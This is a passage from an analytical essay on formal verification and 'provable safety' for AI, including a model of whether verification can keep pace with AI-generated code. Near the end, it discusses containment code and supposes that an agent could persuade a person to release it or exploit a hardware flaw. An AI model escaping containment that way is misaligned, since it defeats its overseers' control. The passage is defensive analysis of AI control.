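The response curves are not directly comparable, because Cireşan and colleagues measured error on the task they cared about, while success on Dafny exercises measures only one part of provable safety. If the specification is wrong, a higher proof score doesn't make the system safer.

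Provable safety also needs a larger new idea than neural networks did. ReLU and dropout were modest changes to a method that already worked, but nobody has even a crude working specification of harm to a person's judgement that more proofs would improve.

Cheap AI labour can also find and fix bugs without proving anything. Ammann argues that this helps attackers as much as defenders, because both can use the same tool, whereas verified software could end the contest between them. That is a good argument for proofs in security, but it is less persuasive for an AI that gives advice, because testing covers behaviour that nobody knows how to specify.

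### A target that moves

The table also leaves out that provable safety has to keep up with AI systems, which improve for the same reasons that proofs become easier to produce. The photographs in ImageNet, by contrast, were no harder to recognise in 2012 than they would have been in 1989, so each improvement in hardware closed part of a fixed gap.

Let G be the factor by which the work of verification exceeds what researchers can do today. If their capacity doubles every a months and the amount to verify doubles every b months, then after t months the remaining gap is

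G × 2^(t/b) / 2^(t/a)

Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

t = log₂(G) / (1/a − 1/b)

The gap closes only if a is less than b. The results below assume a thousandfold gap and a capacity that doubles every six months.

| Doubling time of the amount to verify | Time until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 60 months |
| 24 months | 80 months |
| 12 months | 120 months |
| 8 months | 240 months |
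| 6 months or less | Never |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has a good measurement of a or b, and the result is very sensitive to both. If capacity doubles every six months and the target doubles every year, the wait is twice as long as for a fixed target, and underestimating G tenfold adds 40 months instead of 20. If the target doubles every six months and capacity only every year, a thousandfold gap grows to 32,000-fold in five years.

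Early signs suggest that b is short. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that verification has not kept pace. She cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a task estimated to take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Even at the seL4 team's lower estimate for a second kernel, proving that much code correct by hand would take about 13 person-years.

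Advocates can reply that the AI that writes the code should also write the proof. Verification would then not have to catch up, but at seL4's ratio of proof work to programming, verified code would cost ten times as much as unverified code, however much of it AI produced. A hospital or a power company might pay that, but a company racing to release a product might not, unless regulators required it or the ratio fell.

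The reply works for software, whose specification describes what one program should do. It helps less with a world model, because the world will also contain more AI systems. A model of an electricity market that was sound when people did the trading might not be once AI agents do most of it. Each change like this enlarges R, the set of things that can really happen, and somebody has to notice and enlarge M to match.

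### Uses that fit the pattern better

Verification is more worthwhile when the thing to verify stays small or changes slowly. Operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries are good candidates because they have exact specifications, many programs depend on them, and a verified version stays verified until someone changes it. Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that his leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections across the internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use such connections where they once had dedicated wires.

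Hardware designs and small neural controllers are also good candidates. The competition's smallest controllers have only 275 weights, and their specifications are about physics that engineers already understand.

Containment code is the use closest to the original aim. It confines an AI agent, checks its permissions or serves as the gatekeeper's proof checker. A rule such as "no process in this sandbox can write to files outside it" is short and stays short as the agent becomes more capable. Proofs that are easy to produce could make such code much more reliable. They could not stop the agent from persuading a person to let it out, or from exploiting a hardware flaw excluded by the proof's assumptions.

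Ammann expects verified infrastructure to be one of the first places where her approach matters, because people or AI systems would then find it harder to cause large-scale damage. The commenter who called the wider proposal vaporware welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another commenter disagreed, arguing that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If a company's safety plan depends on who controls its most capable system, protecting that system from theft is part of the plan.
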